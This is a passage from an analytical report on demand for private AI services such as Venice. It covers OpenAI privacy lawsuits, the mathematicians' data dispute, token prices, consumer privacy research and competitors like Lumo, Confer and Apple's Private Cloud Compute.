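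Even a conversation's title can reveal sensitive information. If ChatGPT titled the nurse's conversation "Telling employer about epilepsy", Meta could learn her diagnosis from the title alone. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, asked whether OpenAI instructs the model to leave sensitive details out of titles. PPC Land notes that the answer would probably have to come from evidence gathered in the lawsuit.

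In August, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Couture was trying to present ordinary website analytics as eavesdropping, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that the company also argued Couture had consented, because its policies tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties. No ruling on the request appears to be public.

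The consent argument may succeed, but it is awkward for a company that wants people to confide in its product, and Venice can use the argument in its advertising whoever wins. In September, two other users sued OpenAI, alleging that outside companies' staff review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

These cases show that some users object, or at least that lawyers expect a jury to object. They are weak evidence of how many users would leave, because a lawsuit can represent millions of people who have never heard of it. And if the problem is tracking code, OpenAI can remove it without any of the secure hardware that Venice offers.

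### The mathematicians' drafts

A dispute in September 2026 raised a separate worry that an AI company might benefit from its customers' ideas. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had also been working on the problem. They had used several companies' models and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

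OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected to the two men. It denied seeing their work before they published it or accessing any specific user's data, but said that, "while unlikely", it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, OpenAI told the *New York Times* it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

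Those two months include the August breakthrough that Buckmaster describes, so the second denial covers the most valuable material. It doesn't cover drafts from earlier in the project, which had been going for most of a year.

Forlini (2026), in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, wrote that the pair had accused OpenAI of combing through their logs. But Buckmaster himself wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything", though he had asked whether the model was trained on their sessions and got no answer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, each side gives its own account of their private conversations, and no independent process has tested either.

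Another mathematician, Thom, had earlier asked OpenAI whether his ChatGPT conversations about a different problem had entered its training data or been available to its system. He received a one-line reply saying they hadn't. Notebookcheck reports that Thom now considers the reply too broad because he thinks it dealt only with direct access.

This may be a better sales argument for Venice than the court cases. A researcher or company with an unpublished idea stands to lose money or credit, and can't easily tell whether a model has learned from a draft. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the question of whether AI laboratories are competing with their own customers. Businesses that fear this could decide to pay for privacy even if ordinary users don't.

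Venice's E2EE mode, however, doesn't support the leading closed models that Buckmaster and Alpöge chose for their work. To keep their drafts from the models' developers, they would have had to use other models.

### The cut in access to Anthropic's models, and VVV's price

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable model, according to BanklessTimes' *Venice Token (VVV) Price Jumps as US Bans Anthropic Fable for Foreigners* (2026). Archetype's account of the loss of access doesn't mention nationality. Either way, the episode is the best support for Dragonfly's claim that whoever delivers AI can decide who gets access. But the company between the developer and the users made no difference in this case, because the government gave the order to the developer.

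The cut also left customers abroad needing a replacement for Fable, but not necessarily a private one. They could have switched to Google or OpenAI, or downloaded a model from DeepSeek.

VVV reached $17.70 that week, 40% above the week's low, which implies a low of about $12.64. This rise does not show that people were rushing to Venice, because the price had been at least as high as $17.70 on 8 June, five days before the article appeared. By 30 June it had fallen to about $12.37, so anyone who bought at the low to profit from the ban was losing money less than three weeks later.

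Even a lasting rise in VVV's price wouldn't have shown that Venice had more customers. Someone who buys VVV on an exchange may never use Venice's models, and is often guessing what other traders will do. Much of the supply is staked or in Venice's treasury, so a modest amount of buying can move the price a lot. Forster and Koh also think VVV benefits from a shortage of credible, easily traded tokens for betting on AI inference. Some buyers may care about AI's growth but have no interest in privacy.

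The public record of burns would be a better test. If the ban brought in customers, burns for new subscriptions should have risen in mid-June. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

### What people say and what they do

Surveys consistently find that people worry about privacy. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 US adults in 2023, 81% of those who had heard of AI expected companies using it to handle personal information in ways that would make people uncomfortable. But people can express this concern without acting on it, and the question didn't cover whether anyone would leave a service.

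Cisco's *2025 Data Privacy Benchmark Study* is more revealing because it covers both worry and behaviour. Of the more than 2,600 privacy and security professionals surveyed in 12 countries, 64% worried about accidentally exposing sensitive information through generative AI, yet nearly half admitted entering employees' personal data or confidential company information into such tools. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if people are worried, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many professionals are careless. If specialists do this, the public is unlikely to be more careful.

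OpenAI's own figures also show how many people confide in ChatGPT despite the risk, though some of them may not know what OpenAI keeps. The company says 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health, and 200 million a month about money. Couture's amended complaint quotes both figures to show how sensitive the conversations are, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026).

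Experiments suggest that people value privacy but give it up easily. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers at a Pittsburgh mall either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Each shopper could then swap for the other card. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one.

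Both groups faced the same choice, so the difference came from what they already had. This is a disadvantage for Venice, because most of its potential customers already use ChatGPT or another mainstream service and so resemble the shoppers with the $12 card. Apple is in a better position because it can make privacy the default on the phones it sells.

Small rewards can also persuade people to share personal data. Athey, Catalini and Tucker studied 3,108 MIT students and reported in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017) that offering some of them a free pizza made them much more willing to share friends' email addresses. This was true even of students who said they cared about privacy. Neither experiment involved chatbots, and a diagnosis is more sensitive than a friend's email address or a record of purchases. Still, the results suggest that people could choose a slightly better or more convenient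 chatbot despite considerable stated concern about privacy.

Search engines offer a long-running, real-world test of demand for privacy. DuckDuckGo is free, takes seconds to try, and has promised for well over a decade not to track searches. The web analytics company StatCounter estimates that it handled a little under 1% of searches worldwide in 2025.

If Venice did about as well in AI, it would have about 10 million users, or 1% of the more than one billion people who use AI. It now has roughly 4 million registered accounts. If 5% to 7% of the 10 million paid Venice's average of $23.06 a month, subscriptions would bring in $138 million to $194 million a year. That could support a company worth $1 billion, but 10 million users is far fewer than the few hundred million Voorhees wants.

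Venice can gain users without persuading them to give up ChatGPT. The nurse could keep using ChatGPT for recipes and open Venice only for her legal question. But Venice's free plan allows about ten text prompts a day, which may be all she needs. People who add Venice for only a few sensitive questions are therefore among the least likely to pay for it.

### What draws customers to Venice

Venice's paying customers show demand for its service, which combines privacy, fewer filters and a wide choice of models. A subscriber may want only one of these.

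The price doesn't help to separate them. Venice Pro costs $18 a month, $2 less than ChatGPT Plus, so its customers, unlike the shoppers with the anonymous card, aren't paying extra for privacy. Someone could choose Venice because it offers many companies' models for less than one subscription elsewhere.

The share of Pro subscribers who regularly use TEE or E2EE mode would be more informative. If it were half, privacy would clearly matter to those people, while if it were 2%, most subscribers would be relying on Venice's promises or paying for something else. Venice could publish the figure without revealing anyone's prompts, but doesn't seem to have done so.

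Video brings in a large share of Venice's credit revenue, although the strongest privacy modes, TEE and E2EE, don't currently support it. This is slight evidence that variety, fewer filters or the weaker privacy modes are enough for the people who spend heavily on video. Forster and Koh think Venice's privacy guarantees could help video grow.

Token rewards probably explain little of the app's growth, since only about 8% of users pay in crypto, but they could explain much more of the API's growth. If holders had spent all the daily credit from the DIEM that existed in early August, they would have used $13.4 million of inference a year, compared with an estimated $20 million to $42 million of credit bought with cash. DIEM would then account for 24% to 40% of API use, or less if some credit goes unused.

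The API's 1.7 million requests a day don't measure how many developers chose Venice, because one busy agent can send thousands. A company that connects its agent to Venice for a cheap model or DIEM credit counts towards demand for "private AI" whether or not it cares who reads the prompts.

On the available evidence, privacy is one reason people choose Venice, but not clearly the main one. Customers write about both privacy and blocked pictures on its feedback board, but the people who post there are unusually engaged, so counting their comments wouldn't establish how common each concern is among all customers.

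### The alternatives

A customer who does want privacy has plenty of other choices. The prices for Lumo, Confer and Duck.ai below are from 2025 or early 2026 and may have changed.

| Service | Method | Price | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | Proxy, deletion promises, TEE or E2EE | Free, or $18 to $200 a month | Over 4 million registered accounts |
| Lumo | Proton runs open-weight models, keeps no logs and encrypts saved chats | Free, or $12.99 a month | Proton has over 100 million accounts across all its services |
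| Confer | Encryption from the user's device to a TEE | Free with limits, or $35 a month | Not known |
| DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai | Proxy and agreements with developers to delete prompts | Free, or $9.99 a month | Not known |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own servers, running software that outsiders can inspect | Included with newer devices | Over 2 billion active Apple devices, many too old to use it |
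| Google's Private AI Compute | Isolated hardware in Google's data centres | Included with some Pixel phones | Not known |
| Meta's Private Processing | TEEs for AI features in WhatsApp | Free | WhatsApp has over 3 billion users |
| Ollama | Models on the user's own computer, or in Ollama's cloud | Free, or up to $100 a month for the cloud | 8.9 million developers a month |

Lumo, made by Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, is the closest substitute for Venice's Private mode. Proton runs the models on servers it controls, so customers know which company handles their text, but those servers still have to decrypt a question to answer it. Proton saves conversations encrypted with a key that only the user can unlock, and people can see their history on several devices, which Venice's ordinary browser storage doesn't allow.

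Confer is closer to Venice's E2EE mode. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, designed it to send every conversation to a TEE. This is easier to understand than Venice's four modes, since a customer can't choose a less private model by mistake. At $35 a month it costs almost twice as much as Venice Pro, so its subscriber numbers would be better evidence of what people will pay for privacy.

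Apple, Google and Meta offer private processing as part of products people already have. An iPhone handles simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to Apple's servers, but only after checking that the servers run software Apple has published for inspection. Meta uses a similar approach to summarise unread WhatsApp messages. These systems cover particular features and don't replace a general chatbot with 200 models. The totals in the table are for devices or apps, so they don't show how many people use the private features.

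Running a model at home gives the most privacy but takes a capable computer and some work to set up. Ollama removes much of that work by letting developers download and start a model with one command. Its cloud service runs models too large for their machines, but using it means sending their text to someone else.

### Other funding for private AI

Ollama raised $65 million eight days after Venice announced the same sum. *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (Dotson, 2026) reported that Theory Ventures led Ollama's round, which brought the company's total funding to $88 million. Ollama said that 85% of Fortune 500 companies use it, including some in government, healthcare and finance. "Use" could mean that a whole company relies on Ollama or that one engineer tried it.

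webAI, which helps businesses run models on their own devices, reached a valuation of $2.5 billion in January 2026, two and a half times Venice's. SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign AI unicorn webAI's value soars to $2.5B after 'double-digit' funding round* (2026) reported that the amount raised was undisclosed, and that the company had raised $60 million four months earlier. Its customers include Oura, which makes a ring that tracks sleep. webAI was also preparing its first consumer app, which could make it a direct competitor of Venice.

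Investors evidently see a market for private AI, but these rounds don't prove that customers are choosing these products for privacy. webAI also promises faster answers and lower computing costs, and developers like Ollama because it is free and convenient. Businesses may be better customers for privacy than individuals, because a hospital that leaks patients' records can face fines and lawsuits, while a person who confides in ChatGPT usually suffers no visible harm.

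### Whether larger companies can copy Venice

Apple, Google and Meta have shown that large companies can build the technology. They also have more money than Venice to spend on audits, secure hardware and defending their promises in court. It would be cheaper for OpenAI to delete conversations sooner and remove advertising trackers from its website, which it could do without building anything new.

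OpenAI has business reasons to keep users' conversations readable. In May 2026 it opened its service for buying ChatGPT advertising to all US businesses, PPC Land reports, a few days after disclosing that it shares user information with marketing partners. OpenAI says the advertising is based on the current conversation, not a profile of the user, and that it doesn't sell conversations to advertisers. Even so, a company that can't read a conversation can't match an advertisement to it or train on it.

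Meta built Private Processing to protect WhatsApp messages, but in December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose advertisements. Larger companies are likely to offer privacy in the features where users demand it, while keeping other data that earns them money. Venice can compete by offering privacy where these companies don't, but so can Proton and Confer.

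Apple is better placed because it earns most of its money from devices and has less need for user data. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base future models on Google's Gemini technology and continue to run its AI features on its devices and Private Cloud Compute. Apple can therefore combine technology from a leading closed-model developer with hardware designed to keep prompts private, which Venice can't yet do.

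Competitors can easily copy Venice's choice of models, and OpenRouter, Kagi and DuckDuckGo already offer many of the same ones. Its tokens are harder to copy, but most customers don't use them. The features large companies are least likely to copy are its permissive image tools and models that rarely refuse requests, because those companies have more to lose from scandals, regulators or angry advertisers. If Apple or Proton makes private chat common, Venice may have to rely more on customers who come for its lack of restrictions.
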